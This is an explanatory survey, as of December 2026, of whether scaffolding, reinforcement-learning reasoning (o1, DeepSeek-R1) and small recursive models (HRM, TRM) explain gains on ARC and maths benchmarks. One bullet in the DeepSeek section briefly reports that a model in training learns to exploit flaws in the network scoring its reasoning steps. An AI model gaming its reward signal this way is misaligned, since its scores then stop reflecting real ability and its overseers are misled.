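Earlier evidence showed that a harness can fail to transfer to new tasks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize gave this as a reason for keeping custom harnesses off its main leaderboard, since scores achieved with them reflect the skill of the people who wrote them as well as the model's ability.

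The 2026 Kaggle contest was a better test of transfer, because entrants had to submit software that ran on hidden games, offline and on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won its ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on one graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Most open models scored below 6% in ARC Prize's own tests, so good scaffolding can still greatly improve a weaker model's score on games that the scaffolding's designers have never seen. But Frieder also compressed the model, sped it up and in one chosen entry used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and concluded that no single component explained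 the result.

### Do the settings reveal ability or add it?

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its software, so testers should use the settings that customers get. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, largely agrees when it comes to general features. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows settings that every API user can access and that nobody developed for the test. He accepts that companies will then run under different conditions, as long as they report the settings and the cost. The Decoder reads this as a concession that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage.

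That article's headline comparison also doesn't establish which model is better, because Sol's 38.3% is from the public set and Opus 5's 30.2% is from the semi-private set.

ARC Prize still reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through one plain interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, said after Astra's release that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

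Chollet's distinction seems right, and the experiments support it. Keeping a model's earlier thoughts gives it no new information about the game and no strategy for playing it, because everything in the record came from the model or from the screen. Similarly, if a chess player forgot their analysis after each move and had only a few notes to go on, restoring their memory would reveal skill they already had. On this view, Astra could already learn the games, and the standard harness hid part of that ability.

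The standard score still measures a real skill, which is choosing what to write down when those notes will be the model's only memory later. Models differ in this skill. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points on the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter. The standard score matters to a company that wants an agent to hand work over to another agent or to a person.

Schema is closer to adding ability, because its designers chose the scientific method for the model and built software to enforce it. But the gap between the two cases is closing. In September, a model used on its own the method that people had to impose on models in July. Given a place to run code, Astra wrote its own simulators and planners for each game without a harness that required it.

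### Verdicts on scaffolding as of December 2026

Chain-of-thought prompting and Tree of Thoughts get the grade "idea returned later in another form". Both produced large gains on the tests their inventors chose, and a sound ablation supported chain-of-thought prompting. Developers then trained models to do what the prompts and search programs had made them do.

The AutoGPT expectation falls under "gain real but from another cause". Capable agents did arrive, and many, including Codex, still run in a loop much like AutoGPT's. But that loop accomplished very little with GPT-4 in 2023, and the models have since improved far more than the loop has.

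Davidson and colleagues claimed that cheap changes made after the main training run could improve a model as much as training it with many times the compute. Later results support this, though the same scaffold can help a great deal on one test and not at all on another. Aschenbrenner's forecast is unresolved until the end of 2027. If the AI remote co-worker he predicted arrives by then, it will be hard to say how much unhobbling contributed, because his use of the term includes training.

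For ARC-AGI-3, the claim that system design unlocks frontier-level performance is rated "gain real but narrow or small", and here the gain is narrow. Letting a model keep its own reasoning during long games added 37 points at lower cost, one of the largest gains that any addition in this history has produced under controlled conditions. The gain can't be repeated on systems that already keep their reasoning.

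## Reasoning learned by reinforcement, 2024 to 2025: a jump without a new module

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes a long private chain of thought before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting had already shown that writing out steps helps, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write better steps. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose sharply. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced the best-documented version of this gain without adding any component to the network, so its work is a useful comparison for claims that a new component improved reasoning.

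### How the training works

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 2,000.

1. The model writes several solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. One solution starts from the total of 5,050, subtracts the even numbers (2,550) and the multiples of 5 (1,050), then adds back the multiples of 10 (550), which it has subtracted twice. It reaches 2,000. Three others leave out the last step and reach 1,450.
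2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the working.
3. The training software calculates each solution's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens in the successful solution become slightly more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely.
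5. It repeats this with other problems, thousands of times.

Over many problems, solutions that include a check or a correction succeed more often, so training makes both more common, even though nobody labels which steps mattered.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the formula for the advantage of solution i, whose reward is rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

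The four solutions above have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four fail, no solution is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

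DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 problems at every step, for 10,400 steps. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, and limited how much each update could change the model.

### How large the jump was

The AIME is an American school mathematics exam with 15 questions, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table gives scores on the 2024 exam from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and from Guo and colleagues. The vote scores use the most common of a model's answers to each question, out of 64 for OpenAI's models and 16 for DeepSeek's.

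| Model | One attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, start of reinforcement learning | 15.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, same base model with conventional training | 39.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, end of reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 86.7% |

The gain was broad. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 rose from the 11th to the 89th percentile of human competitors in programming contests, and from 51% to 77% on a set of hard science questions. It gained only three points on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-4o already scored 88%. People also did not prefer o1-preview's answers on some ordinary writing tasks.

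In December 2024 OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A version using 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. François Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). General language models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, GPT-4o's score. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, which may have helped.

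OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1 and o3, so their scores alone can't rule out a new component. R1-Zero is better evidence that none was needed. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, a transformer with 671 billion parameters already trained to predict text. This changed only the weights and left the layers and their connections the same.

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% overstates what this training added, because a base model hasn't learned to answer questions in the required form. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base but trained conventionally on example answers and human preferences, is a fairer comparison. It scored 39.2%, about 39 points below R1-Zero. R1-Zero also beat V3 on science questions (75.8% to 59.1%) and recent programming problems (50.0% to 36.2%). It was much worse than V3 at following instructions about format and at editing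 existing code. DeepSeek needed several more training stages to turn it into the released model, R1.

R1-Zero also uses much more computation per answer. Its solutions grew steadily longer during training, and when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in the run, both length and accuracy jumped. Spending extra computation on separate short attempts seems to help far less. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and voting over 16 attempts, or about 11,400 tokens, hardly raised its score. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the view that later steps must be able to build on earlier ones.

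Another possible explanation is that the base model had already seen text from reasoning models. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its training data, so it repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. Reinforcement learning took this model to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. So the method doesn't depend on copying o1, although the smaller model gained much less. Two other small base models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, didn't improve on the AIME.

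### What observers thought was inside o1

Many observers expected o1 to contain a search program like the one in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves, using one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Press reports about a secret OpenAI project called Q* had encouraged this expectation, and so had OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, who was known for search methods in poker.

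From the New World's *OpenAI's o1 “Strawberry”* suggested that o1 blurred the line between chain of thought and tree search. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, thought o1 probably used reinforcement learning similar to AlphaGo's, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Do o1 models search?* (2025). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, made the most specific guess, that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step during training and that a verifier chose among possible next steps when the model answered a question.

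Lambert changed his mind within three months. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that o1 could be generating one long chain of thought, having been trained mostly on whether its final answers were right. On this view, the model searches during training by trying different solutions, and no separate program builds a tree. He still expected OpenAI to use other models to find errors in the middle of failed solutions. He was inferring this from public material, but his account was close to the even simpler recipe that DeepSeek published in January 2025.

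OpenAI consistently credited o1's reasoning to reinforcement learning. Its launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, says that o1 learned to correct mistakes, break down hard steps and change its approach when one fails. Three of its researchers gave a similar account in an October 2024 talk with the same title. These statements don't rule out that OpenAI used tree search somewhere.

OpenAI used a kind of verifier for some of its headline results. A learned scoring function that chose among 1,000 answers raised o1's AIME score to 93%. At the 2024 programming Olympiad, a specially trained version of o1 scored 213 points when software selected which programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 with random selection. But o1 reached 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, so the scoring function can't explain the main jump.

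DeepSeek had tried both of the popular guesses. Guo and colleagues list three problems with rewarding individual steps.

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge automatically whether a step is correct.
- A model under training learns to exploit the flaws of the network that scores its steps.

DeepSeek's tree search split each answer into parts and used a second network to estimate which partial answers were promising. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train well enough to guide the search.

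Guo and colleagues warn that their failures don't prove either method incapable of producing a good reasoning model. Both still helped to choose among answers after training. Researchers also kept working on tree search, and *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a way to build it into reinforcement learning by extending solutions 256 tokens at a time. But DeepSeek's results do show that a model can make a jump of this size without either component.

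### Does reinforcement add ability or draw it out?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use what it already knows, the jump of 2024 began in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the premise using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

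A made-up case shows why k, the number of attempts, matters. A base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

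Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Models that learned from a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) solved more problems than their base models at every number of attempts.

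Lucky guesses could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. On the AIME, 1,024 random whole-number guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that trained models then do better at every k. But Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

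Later experiments mostly support the view that short training draws out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing a base model, Olmo-3-7B, to begin each answer with a full stop, a paragraph break and the word "Okay" raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The opening contains none of the calculation needed to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning had itself raised the probability of the same opening from 14% to 65%.

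The cue worked because of the model's training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" also produced reasoning. This makes the result weaker evidence about 2024, because Olmo had been trained on long worked reasoning before any reinforcement learning. Base models from before o1 were trained on much less of it.

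*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only 3.5% of those successes held up. But all 20 starting models already wrote long chains of thought, so the study measures the gain from a further round of training, not the original jump.

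*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct solution. The model will therefore keep improving on problems it can sometimes solve but learn almost nothing from those just beyond its reach.

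The best evidence for new ability comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The model first got better at single rules, then began to merge them into valid shortcuts, such as "bae becomes a". On the two hardest groups of test problems, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16.

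Those problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit into 256 tokens. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build procedures that were absent from the training data, but these procedures helped by making solutions shorter. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found valid shortcuts in a 4-billion-parameter language model they trained to simplify logic circuits, so the effect isn't confined to their toy system.

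The state of the model before reinforcement learning probably explains much of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a partly pretrained model raised its score whether it had one attempt or 32. When the model was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly improved what it could already do.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes three situations. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, as long as a few attempts succeed. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that could carry out every step separately did not improve when they never produced a full solution, but a modest number of worked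 examples was enough to start the learning.

On this evidence, most of the measured gain in small and medium-sized models came from drawing out ability the models had gained in pretraining. Researchers have published far fewer such tests on the largest models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies R1-Zero's approach to a trillion-parameter model. It still calls pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound", but also reports that harder training problems extended the model's limits.

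The difference between drawing out ability a model already has and adding new ability matters less on long tasks. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.99%, it will succeed nine times in ten. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before.

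### Who saw it coming

Researchers who thought that models needed more serial computation before answering were right about the problem. o1's accuracy rose steadily as it spent longer thinking, and R1-Zero's solutions grew longer as it improved. But length alone doesn't explain the gain. Wang and colleagues found that some openings made a base model write twice as much as the opening "Okay" did, yet the model still scored below its normal level. The extra steps have to help the model reach a correct answer, and reinforcement learning selects for steps that do.

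The proposed remedies turned out to be unnecessary, since an ordinary transformer could learn to take the extra steps in the text it generated. Adaptive computation time and the Universal Transformer had put those steps inside the network, and Tree of Thoughts had put them in a search program.

The basic approach was already public in 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR. Their method had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that reached correct answers. This resembles DeepSeek's loop without the penalty for failed attempts. But Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR only on limited tasks and didn't predict a jump in general reasoning.

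Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more accurate prediction in June 2024. In the essays that introduced "unhobbling", he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their errors, make plans and think productively for much longer. He named the right method three months before o1 appeared, but he didn't say how large the gain would be. He had also recently worked at OpenAI, so he may have known where its research was heading.

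Noam Brown made a bolder forecast on the day of o1's release. In a post that LifeArchitect's *o1* (2024) quotes, he wrote that future versions should think for hours, days or even weeks, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He gave no date. Twenty-six months later, in November 2026, the Lean community certified a proof by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude.

The claim that o1's jump in reasoning required tree search or a step-by-step verifier gets the grade "gain real but from another cause". The gain was as large as the claim's proponents believed, but DeepSeek reproduced it on an unchanged transformer by rewarding correct answers and letting the model write for longer.

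## Small recursive models and the ARC puzzles, 2025

Six months after OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, a small company in Singapore reported strong scores on the same puzzles from a network with 27 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as DeepSeek's R1. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) credited the result to a new architecture modelled on the brain. The code was public and a full run cost about $150, so other researchers could test each part of the model, and they checked this claim more thoroughly than most claims about a new component.

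### The puzzles

In 2019, François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. In a made-up example, the first grid of each pair contains outlines of rectangles, and the second contains the same rectangles filled in with yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second one, with every cell correct.

According to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025), ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, and ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor from 2025, has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. Human tests in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) established that people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task without training. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps hidden tasks, some for checking outside claims and some for its annual contest.

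### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Wang and colleagues start from the familiar claim that a transformer's fixed depth limits what it can work out in one pass. They call chain of thought "a crutch", because one wrong written step can ruin the rest. They propose latent reasoning, in which a model carries its reasoning forward in its internal numbers instead of in written words.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module for detailed calculation and a slow module for planning. Each is a small four-layer transformer that keeps its own internal state, z_L for the fast module and z_H for the slow one.

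1. An input layer turns the puzzle into a list of numbers, x.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using the formula z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x). The slow module's state stays the same meanwhile.
3. The slow module updates its state once: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).
4. Steps 2 and 3 happen again, and an output layer then reads a complete answer from z_H.
5. The model starts another round from its current states and tries to improve the answer, for up to 16 rounds.

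HRM calls its modules six times per round, for a total of 24 layers of calculation, or 384 over 16 rounds. It therefore runs more layers in sequence for each answer than an 80-layer language model runs for each token.

After each round, a learned stopping rule compares a score for halting with a score for continuing. The rule resembles Graves's adaptive computation time. It mainly saves training time by letting the model move on from a puzzle it has already solved. At test time, HRM runs all 16 rounds.

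The training program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights, a method called deep supervision. To save memory, it doesn't trace errors back into earlier rounds, and within a round it traces them only through the last call to each module. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that further updates would hardly change the states by then.

A language model gets an ARC task's example pairs and new grid together in its prompt, but HRM gets only the new grid and a label that identifies the task. HRM therefore has to learn during training which rule goes with which label, so it must train on the worked examples of the same tasks it will be tested on, although it never sees the test answers. The software also rotates, flips and recolours each task, creating up to 1,000 versions of it. At test time the model answers the altered versions, then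 the software undoes the changes and picks the most common answers.

### The claim and its reception

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 75% of a set of 30-by-30 mazes, after training on only 1,000 examples of each. The language models the researchers tested solved none of the puzzles in either set.

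The comparison was between a specialized model and general-purpose ones. HRM had trained only on ARC-style tasks, including the evaluation tasks' own examples, whereas the language models first saw each task in the prompt. The phrase "only 1,000 examples" can also mislead, because 960 tasks with up to 1,000 versions each come to as many as 960,000 variants.

The abstract presents HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems", but gives no date and no expected size of gain for tasks other than the puzzles. By ARC Prize's count, posts about the model on X drew more than four million views, and YouTube videos about it drew another 475,000.

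### What ARC Prize found

In August 2025 ARC Prize tested HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32%. The foundation called this impressive for such a small model. It considered the nine-point drop from HRM's score on the public tasks to be on the high side of normal variation, since the hidden tasks may be somewhat harder. With only 100 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about five points. A model that had only been fitted to the public tasks would probably have scored 10% or less.

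On the 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks HRM scored 2%, or two or three tasks, which ARC Prize didn't consider meaningful progress.

ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the public ARC-AGI-1 score again. The exact figures for the first two rows come from a later summary of the same experiments.

| Change to HRM | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Falls by 3 to 5 points (39.0% to 35.7%) |
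| Training with one round and no refinement | Falls by about 20 points (39% to 19%) |
| Fixed 16 rounds in place of the learned stopping rule | Falls by a few points at most |
| Training only on the evaluation tasks' own examples | Falls by 10 points (41% to 31%) |
| 300 altered versions of each task, not 1,000 | Almost no change |
| 30 altered versions of each task | Falls by up to 4 points |

The hierarchy, which gave HRM its name and most of its publicity, raised its score by at most five points over a plain transformer. The true gain may be smaller, since the transformer used less computation and nobody had tuned it. The two designs scored the same with a single round. Adding or removing steps inside the modules lowered HRM's score.

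Refinement mattered far more, and the first extra round added 13 points. But most of the benefit came from refining during training, where deep supervision seems to have produced better weights even for a network that answers in a single pass. When ARC Prize took a model trained with 16 rounds and let it answer after one, it still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one round. If the total benefit of refinement is about 20 points, the extra rounds at test time account for roughly five.

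When HRM trained on only the evaluation tasks, without the other 560, it kept three quarters of its accuracy, so it learned each rule mostly from that task's own examples. ARC Prize describes this as using training to write a small program for each task into the weights. It compares HRM to CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that trains a new network on each puzzle and scored 21%. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would do about as well if it trained on one task at a time, but didn't test this.

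### A smaller model without the hierarchy

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montréal, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in *Less is More*. Jolicoeur-Martineau thought HRM relied too heavily on biology and on the assumption that its states settle. HRM makes only four module calls before it applies the training shortcut, and the states were still changing even in the longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted.

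TRM replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network, and its paper drops the brain analogy. The model keeps a current answer, y, and a set of intermediate results, z. The network updates z six times, each time using the puzzle, y and the previous z, and then updates y once. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, as in HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's "slow" state was just the current answer.

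| Test | HRM, 27 million parameters | TRM, 5 to 7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55% | 87% |
| Maze-Hard | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM, which has no hierarchy, did better than HRM on every test. The TRM paper also included a table of ablations on Sudoku, which HRM's paper lacked. Giving TRM two separate networks lowered its score by 5 points, and cutting the number of updates per round lowered it by about 14. The largest drop came from changing how TRM is trained. TRM traces errors back through a whole cycle of updates, and replacing this with HRM's shortcut lowered the score from 87.4% to 56.5%, almost exactly HRM's level. So the large gain on Sudoku depended on a better training signal, while the simpler design mostly made the model smaller.

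The 14-point gain from extra updates is evidence that serial depth helps, at least in Sudoku. But the version with fewer updates also did less computation, and Jolicoeur-Martineau didn't test whether a wider network with fewer updates but the same total computation would have made up the difference.

ARC puzzles need much less depth. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* checks the answers of a released TRM after each of its four cycles. The model solved 38.25% of the tasks after the first cycle and 40.50% after the fourth, and two more cycles changed nothing. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle made a larger difference, as a single attempt scored 29.25%. These results cover one version of the model, which was trained with fewer cycles than the strongest one in the original paper.

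According to the same technical note, TRM solves no puzzles when given a wrong or blank puzzle label. This follows from the design, because the label is the network's only indication of which rule to apply. A language model would do just as badly without the examples in its prompt. TRM's main limitation, which HRM shares, is that it must be trained on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle.

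An ordinary transformer can also reach these scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small one that trains from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It has labels for each puzzle, as HRM does, but no recursion, and it gets 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison isn't matched for compute, but if a plain transformer gets within a point of TRM on both tests for less than a dollar, recursion can't be essential to scores at this level.

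### Sudoku, and whether HRM guesses

Sudoku is a better test of repeated calculation because one digit can depend on a long chain of others. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026), Ren and Liu examined how HRM's answers change from round to round.

HRM could solve very hard Sudokus and yet fail on a grid with one empty cell. On nearly complete grids, it often found the right answer early and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little training in keeping a finished grid unchanged. Its failure to keep correct answers also undermines the training shortcut's assumption that the state stops changing once the answer is right.

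On hard puzzles, the number of errors stayed about level for many rounds, then either fell to zero in a single step or never fell. Averaged over many puzzles, these sudden drops look like smooth progress, which may be why people described the process as gradual refinement. In some failures, the model settled on a wrong grid with few visible conflicts.

Ren and Liu concluded that HRM appears to be guessing, and they used this idea to improve it. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles, with some of the missing digits filled in, raised accuracy from 55.0% to 59.9% and removed the failures on easy grids. They then gave the model more attempts by running it on altered versions of each puzzle and by using several trained versions of the network. Together, the three methods raised accuracy to 96.9%, well above TRM's 87%. About 37 of the 42 points gained came from the extra attempts, with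 no change to the architecture.

"Guessing" is probably too harsh a word. Filling fifty empty cells at random would almost never give the right answer, so a network that solves half of these puzzles must be using the rules of Sudoku somehow. The evidence fits a search that makes a few well-informed attempts and sometimes gets stuck. It doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' description of a slow planner directing a fast worker through the puzzle step by step.

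### The case for the defence

The HRM team answered some of the criticism in conversation with ARC Prize. They said they had tried giving the model a task's examples directly, which worked well on larger sets of ARC-like puzzles. But they said labels did significantly better with as little data as ARC provides, and that changing the design would be a hard engineering problem. ARC Prize didn't repeat those experiments. The team was also working on separating training from testing so that they could enter the 2025 contest.

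ARC Prize roughly reproduced HRM's headline result and found no leak of test answers. HRM's 5% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks was the best result from an open-source approach at the time, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 4.9%. No one had shown before that a network this small, with no pretraining on text, could score so well on these puzzles. TRM, which probably would not exist without HRM, then won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest.

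But almost all of this defence concerns size and cost. It supports the claim that small networks can learn hard puzzles from little data, but offers hardly any evidence that a hierarchy is the reason they can.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 2% to over 90%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose a great deal, but the best ones came from language models rather than small recursive networks. If those networks were the missing component, they should have kept improving as people worked on the benchmark. The table mixes hidden and public tasks, so small differences between scores mean little.

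| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | August 2025 | 2% | 27-million-parameter recursive network |
| TRM | October 2025 | 8% | 7-million-parameter recursive network |
| NVARC, contest winner | November 2025 | 24.03% | Language model with 4 billion parameters |
| Frieder's entry | December 2026 | 87.22% | Language model with 176 billion parameters |
| Fields Model, contest winner | December 2026 | 91.25% | Runs offline within the contest's limits |
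| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | Commercial language model |

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, fine-tuned a small language model, generated many artificial puzzles for it, and trained it further on each test task's examples. They also used parts based on TRM. Their entry cost about 20 cents a task to run.

ARC Prize (2025) drew a broader lesson from that year's results, declaring that "refinement is intelligence" and that it expected refinement loops to push AI reasoning further in 2026. Later that December, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks by running GPT-5.2 inside software that refines its answers (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). The forecast was right in a loose sense, but "refinement" covers HRM's training method, Poetiq's scaffolding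 and a model that corrects itself in a chain of thought, so the forecast's success can't be credited to any one component.

The ARC-AGI-2 track of the 2026 contest, which also ran offline on limited hardware, had a target of 85% on private tasks. The foundation announced on December 4 that four teams had passed it. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to adapting systems at test time.

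Frieder's paper describes one leading entry in detail. Several copies of a language model work separately on each puzzle. Each copy writes and tests a program to turn the first grid into the second, and another stage, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. The language model has about 25,000 times as many parameters as TRM and runs, in compressed form, on four modest graphics cards. Unlike HRM, this system writes its rules explicitly as code. ARC Prize had suspected in 2025 that HRM's refinement wouldn't generalise because the rule it learned stayed hidden in the weights.

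Commercial models, which were not subject to the contest's limits, reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. It lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Small models have improved as well. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard, more than four times TRM's score. That is also higher than the 2025 winner's score, and the model is about a fiftieth the size of the winner's. Research on learning from little data has advanced since HRM, even though it no longer sets the records.

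### Verdicts as of December 2026

The claim that HRM's hierarchy unlocked strong reasoning gets the grade "gain real but from another cause". A plain transformer scored nearly as well on ARC, and TRM beat HRM without the hierarchy. Most of the gain came from deep supervision, altered copies of the puzzles and training on each task's own examples. On ARC, most of the outer loop's benefit remained when the trained network answered after a single round, although the loop could itself be counted as an architectural addition and is a large part of the published design.

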